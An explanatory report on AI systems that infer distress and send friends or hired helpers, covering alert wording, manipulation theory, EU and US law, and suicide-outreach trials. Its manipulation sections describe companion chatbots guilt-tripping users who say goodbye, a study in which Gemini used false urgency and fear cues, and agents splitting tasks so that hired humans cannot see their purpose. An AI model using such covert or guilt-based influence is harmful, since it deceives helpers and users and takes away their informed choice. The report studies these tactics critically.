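> Sam chose you as a contact. At 11:40 tonight Sam typed something that our software flagged, and a trained reviewer thinks it may be about suicide. We could be wrong. Can you call Sam now and ask directly? If you can't, reply NO and we will try someone else. You are not responsible for keeping Sam safe. If Sam has taken something or is about to act, call an ambulance. If you can't reach Sam in ten minutes, reply HELP and our crisis worker will take over.

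The message asks for a call instead of a visit, so the friend can act as a second check. It gives the time and source so she can judge whether the alert is out of date or Sam might have been writing a story. Like OpenAI's notices, it doesn't quote the conversation.

An operator that knows how many of its alerts are right could include that figure in the message. Most friends would probably call if told that about seven in ten alerts are right. They might not if the figure were about one in eight, even though a call can still be worthwhile at that rate, so the message should add that a call does little harm if the alert is wrong. Leaving out a low figure to get more people to call would be deceptive.

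Besides wording the message carefully, the operator must be able to provide what the last few sentences offer. The friend can decline safely only if there is someone else to ask, and "reply HELP" is worse than nothing if no crisis worker is on duty at midnight. An operator without such staff should tell the friend which local crisis line or emergency number to call.

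## Manipulation and covert influence

An operator could probably get more friends to call by leaving out facts such as how often its alerts are wrong or that software was involved. It could also use what it knows about someone's mood for its own ends. Philosophers disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation, which affects what an honest alert has to contain.

### Persuasion, nudging, coercion and manipulation

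Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend the best-known account in *Online Manipulation* (2019). Applied to a friend whom a system wants to send to Sam, their distinctions look like this:

- *Persuasion* gives her reasons or incentives that she can weigh for herself. The operator says what worries it and asks her to go.
- *Coercion* leaves no acceptable alternative. A school tells its counsellor to go or lose her job.
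- *Nudging* changes how a choice looks without removing options or changing the incentives much. The alert has a large "Call now" button and a small "I can't".
- *Manipulation* is hidden influence. The friend isn't aware of what is steering her decision and couldn't easily find out.

Nudging and manipulation overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who tells patients that 90% survive an operation, knowing that fewer would agree to it if they heard that 10% die. Philosophers haven't settled whether that is manipulative.

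On the hidden-influence account, manipulation can benefit its target. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who try to stop someone drinking by posting articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She stays sober, as she thinks she should, but her friends have still manipulated her because she doesn't know about their plan.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. In an example the paper takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He hides nothing, yet most people would call this manipulative. Susser and colleagues would reply that a daughter who recognizes the guilt trip has either given in to bad reasons or, if she couldn't resist, been coerced.

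Klenk first described manipulation as *careless* influence. The manipulator picks a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person a real reason to act. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference", because many manipulators plan with great care.

### A friend who isn't told about the software

The two accounts agree about some messages and disagree about others.

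| What the friend gets | Hidden influence? | Manipulation on Klenk's account? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our software flagged something Sam typed. Can you call?" | No | No |
| A calendar reminder, "You haven't seen Sam lately", secretly set off by a distress alarm | Yes | Yes, if the operator chose it only because it works |
| A call from a crisis worker who explains what Sam typed but not that software found it | Partly | Probably not |
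| "Our software flagged Sam. If you stay at home, you'll have to live with it." | No | Yes |

The calendar reminder may be true, and not having seen Sam lately may even be a good reason to visit. But that isn't the operator's reason, and the friend can't know that tonight matters more than Saturday.

The crisis worker's call is a harder case because the friend hears the real concern but will probably assume that a person noticed it. If only one in eight of the software's alerts is right, the worker has left out a good reason to doubt the concern. An operator that wants to be safe on either account should mention the software.

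A label isn't enough, because the guilt-tripping message discloses everything the hidden-influence account requires and still bullies the friend. The operator should also check that each sentence gives her information relevant to deciding whether to go.

Sam can be misled too, if the friend turns up and says she was just passing. She may mean it kindly, but Sam then decides whether to let her in and what to tell her without knowing that she came because of an alert.

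### Using someone's low moments

A company that can estimate when someone feels low can choose that moment to send them an advertisement, a plea to stay in its app or a visitor they would otherwise turn away. Susser and colleagues cite journalists' reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook denied offering such a tool. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to influence based on inferred emotion, but the reports cover only what advertisers could buy and don't address whether the targeting worked.

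Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published Facebook's emotional contagion experiment in 2014. For a week in January 2012, the company changed the news feeds of nearly 690,000 people, showing some of them fewer of their friends' posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Showing people fewer negative posts had similarly tiny effects in the other direction.

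Facebook didn't tell these users about the experiment and relied on its general terms for their consent. The influence was therefore covert, but it didn't depend on estimating anyone's mood, because Facebook assigned people at random. The researchers measured only displayed emotion, by counting words. Such a small average effect is no evidence that a feed can drive someone to despair, although the effect could have been larger for a few vulnerable people.

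Chatbots can have a much larger effect on what people do next. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. On each of six apps, a language model played the user 200 times, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye. Together, five of the apps made an emotional appeal or ignored the goodbye in 374 of 1,000 cases, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did either, so a company can evidently build a companion app without these tactics.

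The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion of their own design for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They randomised its answer.

| The chatbot's answer | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A plea not to leave, because it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
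| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that such answers raised engagement by "up to 14x". This figure must refer to the number of messages, since time spent rose about sixfold. It looks large partly because people who got a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing more. Curiosity and anger, not guilt or enjoyment, accounted for the extra engagement. Three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many seem to have answered only to be polite.

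The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so someone with a real reason to leave might leave sooner. Fifteen minutes is also too short an acquaintance to create much guilt, and a message about a friend of ten years could be far more effective. An explicit goodbye triggered the appeals, so the study can't show whether estimating a user's feelings would make them stronger.

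If it does, a poor estimate would hinder an advertiser less than it would a dispatch operator. An advertiser profits even if its estimates are only slightly better than chance, and loses almost nothing when one is wrong, but an operator that sends the police based on a wrong one can do serious harm.

### Getting the helper to say yes

An operator can pressure a reluctant friend with guilt, false urgency or an invented reason, such as telling her that Sam asked for her. Telling her that a situation is urgent is not manipulative when it is true. If Sam has taken an overdose, she needs to know that minutes matter.

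The largest recent experiment on manipulation by AI suggests that AI systems may use manipulative tactics without being instructed to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and others read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

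The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal of arguing for one option. In one version they told it to use manipulative cues, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. In the other they told it not to deceive anyone and didn't mention those cues. In the policy conversations, another language model found at least one cue in 30.3% of the replies written with instructions to use them and in 8.8% of those written without. An operator that tells its software only to get the friend to go should therefore expect some appeals to guilt or fear in the messages.

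Talking to the model usually changed people's views on policies and investments more than reading the cards did, but the results for supplements were mixed. The version instructed to manipulate was often no more effective than the other, and people were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear. Those appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. The researchers didn't randomise individual cues, so their data can't separate these explanations.

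*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people made financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. Chatbots given only the aim of manipulating people swayed them as effectively as chatbots equipped with established psychological strategies. If this holds more widely, an operator could manipulate its human helpers without any expertise in psychology.

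Neither experiment tested emotion inference. In Sabour's trial, "emotional" describes the subject of the decision. The stakes were also lower than they would be for a helper who gets a message at midnight saying a friend may be dying. That message might leave the helper as uncritical as the students who followed Robinette's robot.

An AI system can also secure compliance by dividing a task so that no helper sees its purpose. Each person runs a harmless-looking errand, and nobody learns that the errands together amount to watching or harassing someone. A helper who sees only one errand may have no sign that something is wrong, whereas pressure through guilt or urgency gives them a chance to notice.

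### When software hires people

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can already pay strangers to run errands. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents post jobs and pick workers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and dealing with others face to face.

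So far this happens on a small scale. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but there is far less work. In February the homepage reported 12,049 jobs, while *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 active listings. The 12,049 figure apparently included every worker slot in every listing the site had ever carried.

People also post most of the jobs. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from one day in May, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that 676 were labeled "human" and only 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot. Nobody outside the company can check these labels. Workers get less privacy than the posters, since 30.9% of the listings asked them to prove their identity.

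Some cases are real, however. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when supplies ran low. RentAHuman's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. Someone in Budapest earned $70 for holding a sign that said an AI had hired them, but Pérez Colomé found that the client was a human artist.

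The most worrying job may be one in Porto that paid €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. The listing gave no reason, and someone did it. The purpose was probably harmless, perhaps a joke or a test, but the worker had no way of knowing. The case shows that people will do a small physical task for a stranger without knowing why.

None of these jobs involved inferred emotion. A system that both inferred emotions and hired people could send a paid stranger to someone it judged to be vulnerable, and the stranger might not know who made the request or why.

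### Faked distress

Outsiders can misuse a system that its operator runs honestly. If a message about suicide brings a helper, anyone who can write in another person's name can have one sent to that person. People already make false emergency calls to send armed police to someone's home (swatting), and automated alerts could give them another way to do it. Bullies could also exploit genuine alerts, as critics of Samaritans Radar feared.

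The account's real owner may also fake distress. Suppose a woman agreed to be her partner's trusted contact and has since left him because he was violent. He can type that he wants to die, and the system will ask her to call him. He may really be suicidal, which makes the alert harder for her to ignore. She needs to be able to withdraw as his contact without the system telling him, and the operator needs someone else to send to help him.

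Operators can't deal with false distress messages by demanding proof, because people in real danger would often fail to provide it. Nor should they ignore someone after a few false alarms, since a person who has exaggerated before may still die by suicide. It is safer to limit what an unverified message can trigger. If it leads only to a call from someone the monitored person chose in advance, a stranger gains little by faking it. The risk is greater when the message leads directly to a police visit, or when the alert reveals the person's location.

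### Is covert direction acceptable if it saves a life?

A well-meaning operator might still argue for secrecy:

1. Someone is in danger, and a visit would probably save her life.
2. The helper or the watched person would refuse if the operator were open with them.
3. If the operator hides its role, the visit will take place.
4. Misleading someone for an evening is a much smaller wrong than letting someone die.

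So the operator may direct the helper covertly.

Premise 4 is the easiest to accept as a moral claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Few philosophers would say the interrogator did wrong on balance. Many would add that manipulation still counts against an action, so the interrogator should prefer an honest method if one would work. The other premises have to show that the operator is in the interrogator's position.

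Unlike the interrogator, who knows there is a bomb, the operator has only an alarm that may be false. If 12% of alarms are real, as in the earlier worked example, the operator needlessly misleads about seven friends for every one it sends to a person in danger. No trial has shown that sending someone because of inferred distress prevents deaths, and in Copenhagen volunteers didn't measurably improve survival even after cardiac arrests.

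People could be asked in advance, a possibility left out of the claim that they would refuse. While well, Sam can name a friend and agree that the system may alert that friend without telling Sam first. If the friend agrees too, both know what the system is for and how it works, and only the timing of an alert is a surprise.

The best argument for acting without consent is that some of the people in most danger will never sign up. But acting without consent doesn't require deceiving the helper. Tree Hole's volunteers know exactly why they are writing to people who never agreed to be contacted.

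Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of the visit. A friend who thinks she is making a social call won't know to ask about suicide, and she may leave after ten minutes because Sam looks tired. The operator can avoid this by telling her the real concern and hiding only the software's role, but then she will probably trust the alert more than she should.

Finally, the harm can last much longer than an evening. If Sam finds out, every later visit from a friend may seem to have been prompted by another alert. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics that kept people chatting also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to drop the app and criticise it to others.

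An invented example shows that secrecy can do more harm than good even if it is rarely discovered. Suppose 70% of alerted friends visit when the operator is honest and 80% visit when it isn't. If 12% of alerts are real and a visit to someone in danger does 100 units of good, secrecy adds 0.12 × 0.10 × 100 = 1.2 units per alert. If each discovery does 30 units of harm to trust, the harm exceeds the benefit when secrecy is discovered in more than 4% of alerts.

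This objection doesn't depend on the claim that manipulation makes people less autonomous, because people can feel betrayed either way. Philosophers dispute that claim. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that any loss of autonomy needs testing.

The argument does hold in one narrow case. Someone says she will swallow the pills in her hand if anybody calls an ambulance. A crisis worker might reasonably send one and keep her talking without mentioning it, because the danger is explicit, telling her could kill her, and the crew know why they are going. The worker should record the decision, and someone should tell her the truth once she is safe. This case does not justify misleading a friend about why she is being sent to help.

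### Safeguards

Four safeguards follow from these cases, and they are worth having even where the legal ban on manipulative AI doesn't apply.

The operator should disclose the source and purpose of every request, including who runs the software. If several people share a task, each should know what the whole task is for. *Teleoperated Humans* (Kaufman, 2026) uses satnav as an everyday example of a computer telling a person what to do. Hardly anyone minds, probably because the driver chose the destination, knows that a program is giving the directions and can ignore them.

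Helpers also need a real right to decline. The system should accept the first "no" without sending a more emotional message. A paid worker who learns the purpose on arrival and leaves should still be paid something for their time, or refusing will be too expensive.

Logs should record what triggered each alert, the exact message, who approved it and what the helper found. They should link all tasks that concern the same person, because a reviewer who sees one errand at a time can't see the overall purpose any more than the workers can. They should also record how the operator chose its wording. An operator that tests several messages and keeps whichever gets the most friends to go could end up using guilt and false urgency without anyone deciding to. This is very close to what Klenk means by carelessness. The logs will contain details of private crises, so few people should be able to read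 them, and the operator should delete them after a fixed period.

Someone must also be responsible for the request. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises AI agents that hire people as legal persons, so naming the software as the sender does not show the helper who is responsible. The alert should name a human being who has the authority to stop the system and can be reached whenever it sends people out. The helper should be able to check that name by calling a phone number on the operator's public website, since anyone who fakes an alert can also invent a name.

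## What the law allows

Under European Union law, the rules for a system depend largely on what it measures and where. An employer can't use a camera to look for distress in its employees' faces. A wristband that infers distress from the pulse will have to meet detailed safety requirements from December 2027. Most of the rules on emotion don't apply to a chatbot that reads typed words. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, and the state laws on chatbots and self-harm mainly require companies to refer users to a helpline.

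In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on *high-risk* ones, and requires openness about others. Some duties fall on the *provider*, who develops the system, and others on the *deployer*, who uses it. An operator can be both.

| | Workplace camera that reads faces | Wristband that alerts a carer | Chatbot that flags written despair |
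|---|---|---|---|
| Uses biometric data? | Yes | Yes | Not if it reads only the words |
| Status under the AI Act | Banned, with a narrow exception | High-risk if it infers an emotion | Usually neither banned nor high-risk |
| What could change this | Monitoring only customers, which is high-risk but not banned | Detecting only pain or fatigue | Analysing tone of voice, or dispatching emergency services |

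### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) count faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats and typing rhythm as sources of such data, but not the content of a text. The definition therefore covers software that infers the student is sad from her slow typing, but not software that infers it from her sentence about seeing no point in going on.

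A chatbot with a voice mode is probably outside the definition if it transcribes speech and analyses only the words, but it is inside if it also uses pitch or loudness to judge the speaker's mood.

Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Detecting a smile or a raised voice doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the software uses it to infer a feeling. A provider can't avoid the rules by saying its software detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

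The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education doesn't itself mention biometric data. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act, but its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise. A school in the EU that used software to infer pupils' moods from their essays would be relying on the Commission's interpretation to stay within the law.

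### Cameras at work and in education

The ban covers the workplace camera and would also cover the one in the student's university library. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the limited reliability, specificity and generalisability of emotion recognition, three of the four conditions Barrett and colleagues used to assess facial expressions. It also cites the imbalance of power, since employees and students can't easily refuse. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

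"Workplace" is a broad term that covers job interviews, video calls and volunteers, so a dispatch service probably couldn't analyse its own volunteers' voices to choose the calmest one. The system that listened to dementia carers for anger would be high-risk if the carer were a daughter looking after her mother at home, but the ban would probably apply if the carer were a paid aide.

The law makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the European Commission interprets it narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device that carries the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements. Detecting burnout or depression among staff doesn't qualify, and neither does general stress monitoring. Safety means protecting life and health, for example by measuring the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery. Even then, the employer must show that no less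 intrusive method would work, and can't use the data to assess the employee's performance.

The guidelines don't address cameras used only to detect an immediate risk of suicide. An employer might argue that such a camera protects life, but the argument looks weak. The employer would have to show that the camera is necessary, and there is little evidence that a face reveals such a risk.

### Wristbands

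A wristband that infers distress from the pulse is an emotion recognition system. The Act allows such systems outside work and education but treats them as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, and state that it is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. Sending the result to a carer is unlikely to make the system less risky.

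Providers can exempt some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health or behaviour, so a wristband that estimates one person's distress almost certainly counts.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system. The Act sets no minimum positive predictive value, so a wristband whose alarms are mostly false isn't automatically illegal.

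The law is less clear when the wristband detects agitation in someone with dementia, because agitation may be an emotion, a symptom or just movement. Much will depend on how the provider describes the product's purpose. If that purpose is medical, the wristband may also be a medical device, which has its own approval process and can be high-risk on separate grounds.

### Chatbots and emergency dispatch

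A chatbot that reads only words can still be high-risk if it helps dispatch emergency services. This category covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, sends first responders, decides who gets them first, or triages emergency patients. The software that listened for cardiac arrests in Copenhagen closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples, an assistant that alerts call-takers to signs of a life-threatening emergency. Another of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that rates the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service.

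A chatbot that automatically sends an ambulance is probably in the category, but one that alerts a friend probably isn't, because a friend isn't an emergency service. Facebook's arrangement is somewhere in between, since people still decide whether to call and whether to send anyone.

The status of volunteer apps is also unsettled, because the Act leaves each member state to define its emergency first response services. The same app could be high-risk in one country but not in its neighbour.

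### Manipulation needs harm

The Act also bans manipulative AI, whatever data it uses. All of these conditions must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
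4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The fourth condition, significant harm, makes the ban much narrower than the philosophical definitions of manipulation. A false calendar reminder that gets a friend to visit Sam may meet the first three conditions, but an awkward evening isn't significant harm. If a guilt-tripping message leads a woman to return to a violent former partner, the ban could well apply.

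A separate ban covers AI that harmfully exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. A temporary low mood isn't on that list, but long-term depression might count as a disability. An app that used its estimate of a depressed person's mood to time harmful offers would therefore risk breaking the ban.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

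| Rule | Original date | Current date | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on emotion inference at work and in education, and on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition and emergency dispatch | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
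| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The wristband's provider can therefore sell it today without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the first unit goes on sale before those requirements start to apply, the provider can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This unfortunately rewards companies for launching early and leaving a product unchanged, when its software should improve as errors come to light. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment doesn't specify which date applies to a wristband that is high-risk both as a medical device and as an emotion recognition system.

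The duty to inform already applies to the wristband's deployer. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the deployer must tell people that the system is operating by the time they are first exposed to it. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, points out that giving this notice doesn't make a banned use lawful, so an employer can't legalize a banned camera system by putting up a sign.

The notice goes to the person whose emotions the system reads, not to the helper. A separate rule requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but only to people who interact with them directly. A helper who gets a single automated text may not count as doing so. The law may therefore let an operator hide the software's role from the helper, although there are good reasons not to.

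### Health data and saving a life

The AI Act applies alongside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A camera that analyses facial expressions without identifying anyone may use biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

That won't help the operator much, because the GDPR also protects data about physical or mental health, and a note that the student may be suicidal very likely qualifies. The Court of Justice held in a 2023 case against Meta that the protection for sensitive data doesn't depend on whether the information is correct, so even a false alarm about someone's mental health can be health data.

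An operator needs a specific legal ground for using health data. The most obvious is protecting someone's *vital interests*, which essentially means their life. For health data, this ground applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A man lying unconscious on a station platform meets that condition, but the student, who is typing and could answer a question, probably doesn't. Whether a severe crisis can make someone incapable of consenting is a hard question, and the answer may differ between countries and patients.

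The vital-interests ground may justify calling an ambulance, but it is a poor basis for monitoring thousands of people beforehand in case one of them is in danger. Explicit consent is a safer basis, and Trusted Contact's opt-in design suits it well. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because staff may be afraid to refuse.

National law can provide another ground. The United Kingdom, which kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, allows organisations to use health data without consent in some cases when necessary to protect a child or an adult at risk. An operator would still need to show that its monitoring was necessary, which is difficult if most of its alarms are false.

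The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Sending police to someone's home would surely count as significant, but asking a friend to call might not. The rule may still apply if a person reviews the system's output. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily, so a reviewer who approves every alert in a few seconds may offer little legal protection.

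### American laws on chatbots and self-harm

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, though this count won't show whether users contacted the service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

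As enacted, neither law requires the company to alert a friend, a parent or the police. Both apply to chatbots that can keep up a relationship with the user, and lawyers can dispute whether that includes a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy and prohibited licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. A therapist there couldn't use the wristband's estimate of distress in treatment, although a family could buy the same wristband. Illinois also requires private companies to get written consent before scanning the geometry of someone's face, a rule that could affect the workplace camera. Courts have rejected some plaintiffs' arguments that the rule covers scans that can't identify anyone.

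The federal Stored Communications Act may apply when a company wants to disclose a user's message to someone else. A provider may disclose a message to a government agency if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Facebook's calls to the police fit this exception. The exception doesn't cover disclosure to a friend, so a company would normally need the user's consent to show a friend the message. Congress passed the law in 1986 with messages between people in mind, and it isn't settled how far the law covers conversations with a chatbot.

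### Who protects the helper?

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers for non-profit organisations and government bodies from liability for ordinary carelessness. It doesn't cover gross negligence or harm caused while driving, such as on the way to someone's house. It also doesn't protect the organisation itself. A friend who responds to an alert from a commercial company isn't volunteering for a non-profit, so the Act probably doesn't protect her.

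She may have to rely on her state's Good Samaritan law, which protects people who help in an emergency. These laws vary by state. In 2008 California's Supreme Court ruled that the state's law covered only medical care, and so didn't protect a woman who had pulled a friend from a crashed car. The legislature extended the law to non-medical care the following year. It now protects ordinary people who help in good faith and without pay at the scene of an emergency, unless they are grossly negligent or reckless.

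A friend who sits with Sam after an overdose fits that description. A friend who phones from across town may not be "at the scene", and if the alert was false, there may have been no emergency. By contrast, federal law on defibrillators protects people who use one in a *perceived* medical emergency, so a volunteer who is honestly mistaken about the emergency can still be protected.

The friend can usually decline without legal risk, because most American states impose no general duty to rescue. Vermont is an exception, with a fine of up to $100. Germany and France can punish people who fail to help in an emergency, but it is uncertain whether an unverified alert would trigger that duty.

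Institutions face greater legal risk. In a 2018 case against MIT, the highest court in Massachusetts held that a university can have a duty to act when it actually knows that a student has stated plans to kill himself. If monitoring software flags such a statement and no employee reads it, a court would have to decide whether the university knew. A university that buys the software to reduce its liability could increase it instead, unless it pays someone to read the alerts.

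## Testing whether sending someone helps

A lawful system may still not help anyone. Its operator has to check both whether the software inferred the person's state correctly and whether she was better off because someone got in touch. Sensitivity and specificity measure only the accuracy of the inference. The software may correctly infer that a student is in despair, but the friend it alerts may panic and call the police. It may also mistake a student's work on a novel for despair, and she may still enjoy the call.

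The closest evidence on the second comes from trials in which health services contact people at risk of suicide who haven't asked for help.

### A sound warning followed by unhelpful outreach

The most instructive trial is *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), led by psychiatrist Gregory Simon. It randomised 18,882 American outpatients who had reported, on a routine depression questionnaire, thinking about death or self-harm on more than half of recent days. The trial therefore relied on what patients reported, not on emotions inferred from their expressions. Their answers were a meaningful warning, because earlier research had put the risk of a suicide attempt among such patients at about 4% over 18 months.

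A computer assigned each patient to one of three groups. The first continued with usual care and never heard from the trial's staff. The second was offered care management, in which a clinician regularly asked about suicidal thoughts through the patient's online health record and encouraged suitable treatment. The third was offered a coached online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a talking treatment that has helped people after suicide attempts. Only 31% of those offered care management and 39% of those offered the course took part.

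| Group | People who harmed themselves | Share over 18 months | Hazard ratio (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 162 | 3.1% | 1 (the comparison) |
| Offered care management | 172 | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Offered skills course | 206 | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference. The trial's abstract prints 3.27% for both usual care and care management, which is almost certainly a slip, since the groups were nearly the same size and had different numbers of events. Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) gives 3.10% for usual care, which fits the count. (Dividing 162 by the 6,187 patients gives only 2.6%. The published shares are higher probably because they allow for patients who left their health system early.)

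The effect of care management on self-harm could be anything from a 16% reduction to a 37% increase. The result for the skills course is more worrying, although its interval only just excludes no difference. Contact with a coach might have led more people to seek treatment for injuries that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. But self-harm that led to hospital or death was also more common in that group, so better recording probably isn't the whole explanation. The hazard ratio for these more serious cases was 1.34, with an interval that includes no difference (0.94 to 1.91).

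Simon suspects that the lack of immediate feedback was part of the problem. NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) quotes him as saying that a team shouldn't keep contacting a patient who finds the outreach unhelpful. In both outreach groups, people who declined had the lowest risk, and people who started but stopped within three months had the highest. This doesn't prove that stopping was harmful, because some may have stopped when they began to feel worse.

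In this trial, months of messages from clinicians with master's degrees and about 14 hours of extra training didn't measurably reduce self-harm. A friend's phone call on a dangerous night is very different, but an operator can't assume that an untrained friend will reduce self-harm.

### Caring messages

*Caring contacts* are short messages, sent over a year or so, that express concern and ask for nothing in return. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, pooled six randomised trials with 6,218 participants. People who got the messages made fewer suicide attempts in the first year, but the results for deaths were consistent with either an increase or a decrease.

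Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) reviewed a broader range of interventions, including short courses of therapy, in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*. Across 23 trials, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with an intervention. When they corrected for small unfavourable trials that may have gone unpublished, the reduction shrank to 16% and was no longer statistically significant, though they doubt that this correction is reliable when trials differ so much. All the participants had sought treatment after an attempt, so hospital staff already knew who they were and what had happened. A stranger flagged by software may react differently to an intervention.

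The largest study of caring letters found no such benefit. In *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) followed American veterans who had called a crisis line. They randomised only whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed the letters, which made no difference. To judge the letters themselves, they compared recipients with other callers, most of whom had called before the scheme began. Within a year, 7.7% of recipients and 7.8% of the comparison group had attempted suicide.

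Reger and colleagues also report that, after statistical adjustment, the letters were associated with more use of mental health care. Before adjustment, recipients were less likely than the others to have had outpatient mental health care (71% versus 75%). The adjustment is hard to trust because the comparison spans the start of the pandemic.

Outreach may also help some people and harm others. *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care* describes a trial in general practices that found no overall effect on repeated self-harm. Among patients with a history of self-harm, the odds of another episode were 43% lower with the intervention, but among patients without that history they were 32% higher. Such subgroup results are often due to chance, but an operator should plan to check whether outreach leads to worse outcomes for people who have self-harmed for the first time.

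### The veterans' programme

REACH VET, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, is closer to a dispatch system. Every month, software estimates patients' risk of suicide from their health records and flags the 0.1% at highest risk at each facility. A coordinator then asks each flagged patient's clinician to review the patient's treatment and contact them.

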